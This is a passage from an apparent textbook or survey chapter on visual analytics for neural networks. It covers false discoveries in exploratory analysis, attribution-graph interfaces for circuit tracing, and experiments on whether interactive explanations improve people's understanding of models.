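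A description of how analysts reason can reasonably leave out truth as a stage, because analysts can't check their beliefs against anything beyond their evidence. But anyone deciding whether to rely on such systems needs to know how many of the resulting beliefs are false.

### How often free exploration goes wrong

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used artificial data with known properties to measure how often people report false insights from visualizations. Over 60% of the reported insights were false.

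*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides by Garg and Wang (2022), describes a study in which university students explored a dataset about sleep, with 10 attributes such as stress and fitness, or one about shopping, with 12. The students used a program that let them chart, filter and compare attributes. The researchers had built half as many real relationships into each dataset as it had attributes and made the rest independent. They translated each reported insight into a precise claim about a mean, a variance, a shape, a ranking or a correlation, then checked it against the built-in relationships or against 100 million records from the same generator.

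Each student reported about 5.5 insights on average. From video, eye tracking and the students' commentary, the researchers identified another 22 comparisons per student that the students made but did not report. The unreported comparisons matter because of the multiple comparisons problem. On pure noise, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. With 28 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

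The researchers also tried three ways of checking the reported insights, with these results:

| Check | False discoveries among insights that pass |
|---|---|
| Statistical test on the same data | 11% |
| Test on the same data, correcting for all comparisons | 6% |
| Test on new data | 4.6% |

An ordinary test on the same data therefore removed most of the false insights. This suggests that the students' main error was mistaking weak patterns for real ones, and that the number of comparisons explains little beyond the difference between 11% and the intended 5%.

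The students' false discovery rate of over 60% would probably have been lower if the data had contained more real relationships. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, of which only 5 were related, so someone who guessed at correlations would have been wrong 89% of the time. Garg and Wang also give a rate of nearly 75%, possibly because one figure includes claims that two attributes are unrelated and the other doesn't.

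Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Odds and Insights*, that the program didn't display uncertainty and that the students had no incentive to be careful. Someone who has to report "any reliable observations" may try to report as many as possible. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with a study by Battle and Heer, in which people answered specific questions using the commercial program Tableau and got at most 25% wrong. Battle and Heer thought their participants might have been more skilled and their tasks more focused. But their figure is an error rate on set questions, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate of false discoveries.

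Counting the comparisons an analyst made captures only part of the problem. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) uses a broader idea from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, which also considers the tests an analyst would have run if the data had been different. The developer made only one formal comparison, between photographs with and without lawns, but if the 40 similar mistakes had shown snow, she would have tested snow. Pu and Kay cite John Tukey, who did much to establish exploratory data analysis but called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

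This objection doesn't undermine her finding. If lawns made no difference, about 18 of the 60 mistakes would fall among the 300 lawn photographs, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. She found 45, almost eight standard deviations more. Chance couldn't plausibly produce that, even across thousands of possible tests. It could more easily produce weaker patterns, particularly when there are many places to look. If she tested all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a connection with lawns at the 5% level, she should expect about 819 false positives if no feature had a real connection.

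### Checks that can be part of the loop

The simplest remedy is to test a finding on data that played no part in suggesting it. In many fields new data is expensive to collect, and splitting an existing dataset leaves fewer cases in each half, so the test may miss real effects. Researchers who study neural networks can usually obtain more photographs or text. But a held-out set no longer provides an independent test once the analyst revises her hypothesis to fit it. If she revises and retests five times, she needs five new sets or a correction for the repeated tests.

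Zgraggen and colleagues' alternative uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and needs no new data. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its place in the order. It accepts that result and all those before it. With 28 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.0018 for the first result and 0.018 for the tenth.

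To use it honestly, the analyst needs a record of everything she compared, including what she dismissed at a glance. The researchers needed eye tracking and interviews to get such a record. A program can log clicks with less effort. Garg and Wang's slides include a rule that counts a filtered chart as a hypothesis that the filter makes a difference, and an unfiltered chart as no hypothesis unless the user says so. The rule would still miss a comparison between two parts of one chart.

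Stating hypotheses explicitly makes the record more precise. Suh, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *A Grammar of Hypotheses for Visualization, Data, and Analysis*, argue that the models of visual analytics emphasise hypotheses but offer few practical ways to assess them. In their grammar, a hypothesis compares two expressions and is either true or false. The developer could write:

AVG(error)[lawn = yes] > AVG(error)[lawn = no]

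Suh and colleagues distinguish between the hypotheses an analyst wants to test, those she can test with her data, and those she can test with a given display. The developer can test the hypothesis above with her table if it has a column for lawns. She can't test it with her scatter plot, which shows only the mistakes, because calculating a rate also requires the photographs the network got right. She can't use either to test whether the dogs' distance from the camera matters until somebody measures it. The grammar could thus be used to warn her that she can't answer a question from the view she is looking at. It doesn't prevent false discoveries by itself, because she can write a hypothesis after seeing the pattern it describes.

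Better displays help to some extent. Sarma and colleagues asked people online to act as managers and decide which sales regions were profitable on average. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each based on 20 of a region's 200 stores, and their pay depended on the quality of their decisions. Those who saw the stores as plain dots did worse, on average, than a program that tested every region without correcting for multiple comparisons. Those who saw a 50% confidence interval or a probability curve for the average did better than that program, but worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which does correct for them. The researchers supplied the hypothesis, so the study doesn't show how well these displays work when people explore freely.

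In 2021 Jessica Hullman and Andrew Gelman proposed treating displays as model checks. They argue that someone who finds a chart surprising is comparing it, perhaps without realising, with how it would look if some model of the data were true. They want programs to make that model explicit, simulate data from it and plot the results for comparison with the real data.

The developer could start with a model in which lawns make no difference. A program would assign the 60 mistakes at random among the 1,000 photographs and chart the result, repeating this several times. Most of the simulated charts would show between 11 and 25 mistakes on lawns, so the real chart, with 45, would stand out. She could then simulate a second model, in which the error rate depends only on whether the photograph shows a lawn, at 15% on lawns and 2% elsewhere. If the real mistakes on lawns mostly involve small, distant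 dogs and the simulated ones don't, lawns can't be the whole explanation. This check would also give her a new hypothesis to test, that the dogs' apparent size matters, whereas a correction for multiple comparisons would only have helped her decide whether to keep the first finding.

The analyst can make the comparison stricter by having a colleague hide the real chart among 19 simulated ones. If she can't pick it out, the pattern probably isn't worth pursuing. She would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking it by guessing. The test only works if she hasn't seen the real chart, so after a long exploration someone else has to take it.

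The result also depends on the model the analyst simulates for comparison. Almost any display of a trained network will look different from random dots, so seeing a difference tells her very little. For a list of activating examples, a more demanding comparison is the same kind of list from a network with random weights. If she can't tell which list came from the trained network, the list gives her no evidence that training produced the feature.

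## Why whole systems are studied

An analyst who wants to compare a feature's activating examples with those from a network with random weights needs a program that runs both networks on the same texts and hides which network produced each list of examples. If the feature then looks doubtful, she will want to see what it is connected to and how the output changes when it is removed. These tasks require a whole system, meaning the views, the operations on them and the computation behind them.

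Researchers often publish papers about whole visual analytics systems. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted 30 such papers among the 111 full papers at the 2021 IEEE Visualization Conference. The practice is controversial because a system has so many parts that it can be hard to say what other researchers should learn from it.

### The parts of a system

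The developer whose network mistakes dogs for tennis balls could use a system with five parts. Data processing would match her 1,000 photographs with their labels and predictions, record a layer's activations and compute a projection. A back end would keep the network in memory and compute on request, so that she could try a repainted photograph. Coordinated views, such as a scatter plot, a grid of photographs and a table of error rates, would show her the results. She could use operations such as selecting, repainting and ablating, and a log would record her steps.

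These parts constrain one another. For example, a button for repainting the grass has to run the network, so it would not work if the back end stored the activations but not the network.

Designers can easily leave out a record of the analysis, because the analysis can go ahead without one. A saved state records the current settings, selections and labels, which is enough for a colleague to open the same display. A history also records the comparisons the analyst abandoned, which she needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

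### From Tzeng and Ma to ActiVis

*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes Tzeng and Ma's 2005 program as one of the first visualisation tools for neural networks. The program drew each unit as a node and showed the activations for one input. This suits a small network, but a layer of 2,048 units, as in the original transformer, would produce too many nodes to read.

LSTMVis, the system for networks that read text in sequence, lets users start further computation from the display. When a user selects a stretch of text, the system uses it as a search query.

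Kahng and colleagues began work on ActiVis in April 2016, in design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. The participants examined their models either by following single examples whose correct answers they knew or by comparing subsets of the data. Some found subsets more helpful when each example consisted of thousands of numbers. Existing tools didn't suit this work well. CNNVis averaged activations over each class but didn't let users feed in examples. ReVACNN showed individual units and a projection, but the two views worked independently, so users had trouble combining what they saw.

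ActiVis shows single examples and subsets of examples in the same table, with a row for each and a column for each unit. The table is linked to a diagram of the network's architecture, a projection, and a list of examples with their predictions. Facebook made the system available on its internal machine-learning platform, where a developer adds a few lines of code to a model and other users don't have to write any code.

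The paper explains the system with an invented user, Susan, whose network sorts questions into six categories. The six classes have clearly different patterns of activation in the table, which suggests the network separates them well, but they overlap in the projection, which suggests the opposite. She opens the list of examples and finds the network labelled many numeric questions as requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", like "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all questions that begin this way into a subset, sees no pattern in its row, and decides to train more models with other settings.

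The table alone would have misled Susan. Her last step is weak, though. Questions that begin with "What is" belong to several categories, so a row that summarises them might look scattered even if the network told them apart perfectly. It would have been better to compare the numeric ones with the descriptive ones. The scenario makes clear how the views fit together, but it isn't evidence that real users would follow the same route. (Kahng and colleagues also present case studies with Facebook staff.)

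### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published an interactive interface for examining how a language model arrives at its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and edges that show how the nodes affect one another. The features come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and keep its attention heads. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the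 same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

For each prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, although this doesn't guarantee that the two models produce them in the same way. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 1.5, the edge between them has a weight of 3.

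Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the user works with a **pruned** graph. To decide what to keep, the program estimates how much each node influences the output along every path. It first converts the edges into shares by taking their absolute values and scaling them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Suppose "say Austin" supplies 75% of the input to the output "Austin", and gets 80% of its own input from "Texas" and 20% from an error node. Along this path, "Texas" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the error node has 0.15. If the matrix A contains all the shares, the influence along paths of every length is

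A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. The table gives their results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

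| Threshold for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Increasing the graph from 55 nodes to 236 raises completeness by 0.17. At two minutes per node, inspecting them all would take almost eight hours instead of just under two.

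The user then inspects the features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version of the interface with four panes. When the user clicks a node in the graph, one pane lists its strongest connections and another shows the examples that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The fourth pane shows the nodes the user has pinned, which form a smaller graph.

From this evidence she writes a **label** for each feature. This is easiest for features that respond to or promote a single word, and harder for the abstract ones in the middle layers. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they made mistakes themselves. In their study of addition, they mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one that represents any sum ending in 5, because of what came next in the example texts. A feature for such sums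 would also respond to 7 + 8. Plots of the features' activations over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 made distinctions like this much clearer.

An analyst can also group features that play the same role into a labeled supernode. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D, so she can group them. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their own groups were and left that for readers to judge.

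### Testing the account

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a shortcut. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features became weaker, while those for "say a capital" hardly changed, as the graph predicted. They then used a prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

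Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. Users can run such tests from the graph itself on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the open version. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "Texas" group and got "Albany", the capital of New York. When Lin suppressed the "capital" group instead, the answer was "Texas". Lin considers this strong evidence but not proof.

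Some details make the tests easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed, which excludes any effect that works by changing them. A tenfold increase in California features could push a model towards "Sacramento" even if it normally uses only the shortcut. A good further test would be to ask for the state's largest city, because features for California as a state should then lead to "Los Angeles".

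Other details make the results more credible. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't fit the groups to the outcome. Ameisen and colleagues also checked pairs of features more generally. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the model. The graph's predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

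### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, which they call difficult to quantify, so it is a rough guide at best. Someone with less practice, or with prompts from a different source, might get a very different figure.

The failures have several known causes. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why attention went there, which is the interesting part. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A graph also omits inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on one feature silencing another.

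Analysing a graph also takes a long time. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. If a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, each such result takes about eight hours, or less if the analyst abandons bad graphs early. Neuronpedia can generate a graph in a few seconds, so a faster computer would save very little time.

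Anthropic announced the open version in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and its development has continued. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report that Neuronpedia can now include attention features in graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Selecting an attention feature shows which pairs of features led it to move information between two positions. The "Aunt Sally" graph lacks this information, but Lin and colleagues don't report how often the new graphs are informative. They also list a tool that shows two features side by side, which helps with faults that are visible only when features are compared.

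Other groups have built related systems. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers academic researchers a simpler alternative interface, which starts a computation in the background when a user intervenes on a group of features. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares graphs from different methods or random seeds to show whether they agree. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reuses Anthropic's display code to study how a graph changes when someone edits a fact in the model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Users can open its saved example without special hardware, but they need a graphics processor to compute a new one.

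### What the published figure omits

The printed diagram for the Dallas prompt has a few labelled boxes and arrows. It leaves out the pruned nodes, the error nodes and many features that survived pruning. In such diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues also leave out features they consider boring, such as those for "this is a math problem", even when the answer requires them. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the reduced diagrams explain.

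The boxes also hide differences between the features they group. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it is still relevant on this prompt. That seems reasonable, but a reader of the diagram wouldn't know about the stronger response to "synergy".

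Lindsey and colleagues say that they simplified the figure for clarity, and that readers can follow the results without the interactive interface, which takes time to learn. The simplified figure suits readers who mainly want the conclusion. Readers who doubt one of the boxes need to see its contents, and the researchers also published the interactive graph for them.

The interactive graph still doesn't show how researchers reached the result. In the open version, the web link stores the whole finished circuit. The link that Hanna and colleagues give for a Dallas graph contains 26 pinned nodes, five labelled groups and a pruning threshold of 0.6, which is stricter than the usual 0.8. It has no record of any rejected groupings, earlier labels or other prompts that gave no clear result.

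### The argument for studying systems

The Dallas example suggests a general argument:

1. Insight comes from a sequence of actions over several views.
2. That sequence depends on how the views, the operations, the speed and the user fit together.
3. The quality of one view therefore doesn't settle the quality of the analysis.
4. So the system must be studied.

Many insights, particularly those about how several parts of a network work together, need more than one picture. To reach the Dallas result, Lindsey and colleagues had to read activating examples, group features, build a second graph and run interventions. But some insights need only one picture. Zeiler and Fergus improved a classifier after seeing faults in its filters, and the bias against female pronouns in the Winogender test is visible in a single table.

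There is better evidence for the second step. In Liu and Heer's experiment, half a second of delay changed how people explored, although the views and the data stayed the same. Participants in Labarta and colleagues' study began to run causal tests once they had a slider. Users matter too, since *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that different researchers sort attribution graph features into inconsistent categories. Kahng and colleagues' complaint about the unlinked views in ReVACNN is weaker evidence, because they were promoting a competing system and didn't test the difference.

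To illustrate the third step, suppose one display leads to the right label for 90% of features but takes 30 seconds per feature, while a plainer one leads to the right label for 80% and takes 5 seconds. In ten minutes with a graph of 55 nodes, an analyst can label 20 nodes with the more accurate display, 18 of them correctly. With the plainer one, she can label all 55 in under five minutes, 44 of them correctly, and use the remaining time for interventions. Ameisen and colleagues similarly report that even imperfect labels let them find a lot of structure.

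The third step has a limit, however. If a heat map looks the same after the model's weights are randomized, an analyst can't learn much about those weights from it, even alongside five other views. A bad enough view can therefore prevent a good analysis of a particular question, although replacing it with a good one wouldn't guarantee that analysis.

The conclusion is too strong. The premises support the claim that testing views separately is not enough, but they don't imply that every view needs a system around it, or that testing the whole can replace testing the parts. The premises also involve the user, so studying the software alone wouldn't be enough either.

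### Objections from reviewers

Wu and colleagues asked 24 researchers, who had first-authored 47 papers on visual analytics systems, what criticisms they had received in peer review. They sorted the 257 criticisms they collected into 36 types, then asked 17 researchers how they would reply. The interviewees paraphrased their reviews from memory, and Wu and colleagues recruited many of the interviewees through personal and professional contacts. The study is therefore useful for learning which objections exist, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

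Critics often complain that a system is too specific to teach general lessons. A researcher who studies weather models, for example, might learn nothing from ActiVis, even if Facebook's engineers found it useful. Some interviewees replied that solving the problem at hand is the main contribution, so generality isn't the goal. Others wanted each system to produce knowledge that researchers could apply elsewhere.

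Wu and colleagues looked for such knowledge in the 30 conference papers. Ten claimed a new visual representation and eight a new algorithm, which might transfer to other problems. Only three listed open-source code as a contribution, and two included reflections on what the researchers had learned. The objection therefore seems fair to many papers, though these counts don't show that systems can't yield general lessons.

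Design studies are meant to produce lessons that apply beyond a single system. Wu and colleagues quote a definition by Sedlmair and others, in which visualisation researchers analyse a real problem that experts face, design a system for it, validate the design and reflect on the lessons. An important step is abstraction, which means restating the experts' problem in terms of data and tasks. For ActiVis, the abstract version might be that people need to compare single cases with groups they define themselves, a need that a researcher with weather models may well share.

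Other researchers can also reuse a system's code. Researchers outside Anthropic have adapted the company's display to other models, and *Circuit-Diff* uses it for a new purpose. All of this work still involves attribution graphs of language models, so it is only modest evidence of the display's generality.

Another objection is that some problems don't need a human. Wu and colleagues' interviewees largely accept this and, like van Wijk, expect researchers to explain why automatic methods fail. The lack of an existing visual analytics system for a problem doesn't justify building one, since there may be no need for it.

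Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand in 2025 because no automatic method was good enough. *ADAG* (2026) presented a program that groups features and describes the groups automatically. If the program works well enough, there is less reason to build an interface for manual grouping, though there may still be reason to inspect unexpected results.

Interviewees disagreed about complexity. A few considered it unavoidable for hard problems, but more of them thought it made systems difficult to learn and use, and one said that many systems never reach real use for this reason. The second step of the argument therefore also counts against some of the systems it is meant to support, because adding a view can make the whole fit together less well. Wu and colleagues suggest finding components that people rarely use and removing them. This needs care, because an analyst might spend an hour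 reading examples and one minute on an intervention, and the intervention could still be the most important part.

### Which part did the work?

When a system combines several parts, it can also be hard to tell why it succeeded. Suppose 12 people solve more problems with a new system than with a notebook. The reason might be the projection, the links between the views, the faster back end or the training they had beforehand, so another team wouldn't know which part to copy.

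One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees proposed ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component and test the system again. Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. Five components that can each be on or off give 32 versions, which would take 320 participants at ten per version. Removing one component at a time takes fewer participants, but it can mislead if two views provide the same information, just as ablating one attention head at a time can.

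But researchers don't have to test every combination. Liu and Heer changed only the delay in one system, so they could attribute the differences to the delay. Researchers could test ActiVis in a similar way by disconnecting the table from the projection and changing nothing else. The objection is a good reason to distrust explanations of why a bundled system worked, but not to stop studying systems. It also matters less to a company that is only choosing between two complete tools.

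### Other units of study

Researchers could instead study a single technique, such as t-SNE or a kind of heat map. They can test it on data with known structure, randomise the network's weights or prove a theorem about it, and the result applies to every system that uses the technique in the same way. For example, they can show without observing users that t-SNE can produce the same layout for well-separated and barely separated clusters. But they can't learn from studying t-SNE alone how often people draw the wrong conclusion from such a layout, or whether a linked table of distances would prevent the mistake.

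Using a task as the unit of study lets researchers compare very different tools. For example, they could compare a notebook, a linked display and a script with no display on the task of finding out why a network labels dogs as tennis balls. Including the script can show that the task needs no human. It is hard to choose tasks that are fair to every tool, and Wu and colleagues' interviewees mention a lack of benchmark tasks and uncertainty about which ones to set. A task with a known answer is easy to score, but it may leave out the part of exploration in which the analyst discovers what to ask.

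For open-ended exploration, it seems best to study the user and the tool together. With the same software, an experienced analyst may notice that a "Texas" feature also responds to unrelated words, while a newcomer accepts the label. Researchers can observe such differences by following people for weeks as they do their own work, which also gives users time to learn a complicated interface. These studies are slow and usually involve few people. If the users are also the designers, as with Anthropic's attribution graphs, their success doesn't show that others could do the same.

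## Whether interaction improves understanding

Watching experienced analysts for weeks can show how they use a system, but not what they would have found without it. To learn that, researchers have to compare an interactive display with a static one and decide what counts as understanding.

### Four outcomes

Papers about interactive displays often merge four outcomes:

| Outcome | What researchers measure | Example with the dog classifier |
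|---|---|---|
| Preference | What people say about the display, including whether it feels useful or clear | The developer would rather have linked views than a printout |
| Comprehension | Whether people can correctly say what the model relies on | She can say that lawns make the answer "tennis ball" more likely |
| Prediction | Whether people can tell what the model will do with a new input | She can pick out the new photographs that the network will get wrong |
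| Decisions | Whether people make better choices | She collects new training photographs that do reduce the errors |

Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on another. People can enjoy a display they misread. If the developer knows that lawns matter but not how much, she can't predict the label for a dog on a small patch of grass. A bank clerk who can predict every output of a loan model may still not know which of its refusals are mistakes.

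People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. The developer's network classifies 940 of her 1,000 dogs correctly, so someone who always answers "dog" predicts its output 94% of the time without having learned anything about the network. A test of prediction therefore needs many cases in which the model does something unexpected.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test randomly assigns people to an interactive or a static version of the same analysis. If one group gets a t-SNE plot and the other a heat map, a difference in scores may come from the type of plot rather than the interaction. The questions need known answers and should be hard enough that some people get them wrong. Researchers also have to record time, because people who look at something for twice as long may learn more from it. A study needs about 64 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting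 a difference of half a standard deviation.

It is hard to make a static version offer the same analysis as an interactive one when people can change the model's input, because no printout can cover every result. A good static version would include the comparisons a sensible designer would plan in advance. If it contains only randomly selected cases, the test partly measures the value of well-chosen comparisons, which a printout could also have offered.

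### Higher scores in more time

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, ran an experiment that meets most of these conditions. They asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to work out how an algorithm decides on graduate school applications. The algorithm was a linear model, not a deep network. It multiplies each of an applicant's 15 attributes by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

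In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed, while in the static versions they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Both kinds came with and without a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up. Cheng and colleagues call the versions with the chart "white-box" and the others "black-box". A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

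Everyone then answered 12 questions. For three of them, the researchers hid the name of an attribute and asked how increasing it would affect the decision. Otherwise people could have guessed the answer, since most would expect a higher grade average to help. The group averages follow from the paper's regression results:

| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 |
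| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that interaction added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. The separate group results imply slightly smaller differences of about 1.8 answers without the chart, 1.5 with it, and a little over four minutes in both cases. The published figures seem to come from a regression that counts the control group together with the static group that had no chart, which lowers the baseline. The corrected advantage in answers is still more than three times its standard error of roughly 0.45, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

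It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from interaction itself. The static version without the chart showed 20 applicants the researchers had picked at random, five for each decision. Two random applicants usually differ in many attributes, so a reader can't tell which difference mattered. With the interactive version, people could change one attribute and keep the other 14 fixed. A static version with 15 pairs of applicants, each pair differing in one attribute, would have been a stronger baseline.

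The paper also describes the recorded time as time spent using the interfaces to answer the questions. If people could keep the interface open, some could have looked up answers by making the change a question described. A correct answer would then show that the tool was useful, but not that the person could explain the algorithm after closing it.

People chose how long to spend, so the experiment can't show whether four more minutes with the static version would have closed the gap. Perhaps interaction works partly by keeping people interested. That would benefit voluntary readers more than engineers who have to finish the job anyway.

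The 12 questions tested both comprehension and prediction. Three were about hidden attributes, four were about which change would help an applicant most, and five were about the algorithm's decisions. Cheng and colleagues analyse only the total score, so most of the improvement could be in either comprehension or prediction. Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong.

Participants also reported how well they thought they understood the algorithm, and this didn't always match their scores. Interaction raised both their scores and their sense of understanding. The bar chart raised scores by about one answer but had no clear effect on how well people thought they understood, so a questionnaire alone would have missed its benefit. Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all five groups.

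These results may not hold for deep networks. In a linear model, an attribute has the same weight for every applicant, so what someone learns by changing it for one applicant applies to all of them. In the two-pixel network, slightly raising the second pixel lowers the cat score on the photograph (1, 2) but has no effect on it at (0, 4), because different units are active. Cheng and colleagues point out that a linear model can approximate a neural network, at least near one input. Their result may therefore apply better to questions about a single photograph than to questions about a whole network. The slider study by Labarta and colleagues used a neural network, but it had no separate static group.

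### Better tools and the same decisions

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people make better use of a model's advice when they can interact with the model. They ran large randomised experiments with three datasets. Two contained records of defendants, and participants predicted whether each one would offend again. The third contained short biographies, from which participants guessed the person's profession. Participants had help from an AI system, and the interactive explanations let them change the input and see how the prediction changed.

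Participants did not make better decisions with the interactive explanations, but they found them more useful. With both sets of defendants, they gave higher ratings to the help they received while deciding, and with one set they also gave higher ratings to the training beforehand. Anyone who had measured only these ratings would have concluded that the interactive explanations were a success.

Liu and colleagues also varied how closely the test cases resembled the AI system's training data. For example, they could train it on older defendants and test it on younger ones, where it should make more mistakes and people should have more to contribute. People with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three datasets when the cases resembled the training data. When the cases were different, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone at judging defendants.

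It is hard for a person to improve on an AI system's results by overruling some of its answers. Suppose the system is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrules it in 20. If she can't tell where it is wrong, about 6 of her changes will correct a mistake and 14 will create one, which leaves 62 right answers. To improve on 70, she has to be right in more than half of her changes. Knowing how the system reaches its answers helps only if it helps her recognise the wrong ones.

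In an exploratory follow-up with the defendants, Liu and colleagues asked people which features they considered important. People who had interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the AI system's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the system. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may have reinforced existing biases.

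Even a careful person who suspects that age matters could easily change the age, see the prediction move and take this as confirmation. But changing any other feature the model uses would also move the prediction, so the test doesn't show which features matter more. A printed ranking of all the features by their effect would show that better than a text box in which people test only the features they already suspect.

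These experiments don't establish whether interaction helps people who develop networks, because participants judged defendants and biographies rather than looking for the cause of a network's errors. A developer who learns that lawns cause mistakes knows to collect more photographs of dogs on lawns. But someone who learns that a model relies on age still has to decide whether its prediction about a particular defendant is right.

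Other research on explanations is similarly mixed. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies in which people used AI help to interpret data or make decisions, and found many contradictions. For instance, explanations that made users more confident in one system raised doubts about their conclusions in another. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that differences in tasks and users caused the contradictions, and want researchers to report how much participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis. This seems sensible. The review doesn't combine the results into an average effect, so it can't show whether interaction helps overall.

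The review also describes two ways control can backfire. In "customisation bias", people trust an output too much because they mistakenly believe it reflects their own knowledge or input. More control also takes more mental effort, and people who feel overloaded may accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it. Customisation bias would fit the results of Liu and colleagues better than those of Cheng and colleagues, who found no change in trust. But Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, and people can rely on a system more than they say they do.

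*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, found that even professional data scientists over-trusted and misused two popular interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. One tool, InterpretML, offers generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable and are not deep networks. The other, SHAP, divides a prediction among the variables that went into it. The researchers studied 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197.

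The study didn't compare interactive with static displays, so it provides no evidence that interaction causes over-trust. It does show that professionals' confidence in a display is poor evidence that they understand it. In a later paper, Kaur and colleagues (2024) note that toolkits such as Google's What-If Tool offer many interactive features, including ones for comparing individual cases. Yet several studies had found that people over-trust interpretability tools and fail to judge the data and the model accurately.

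### Scores near the ceiling

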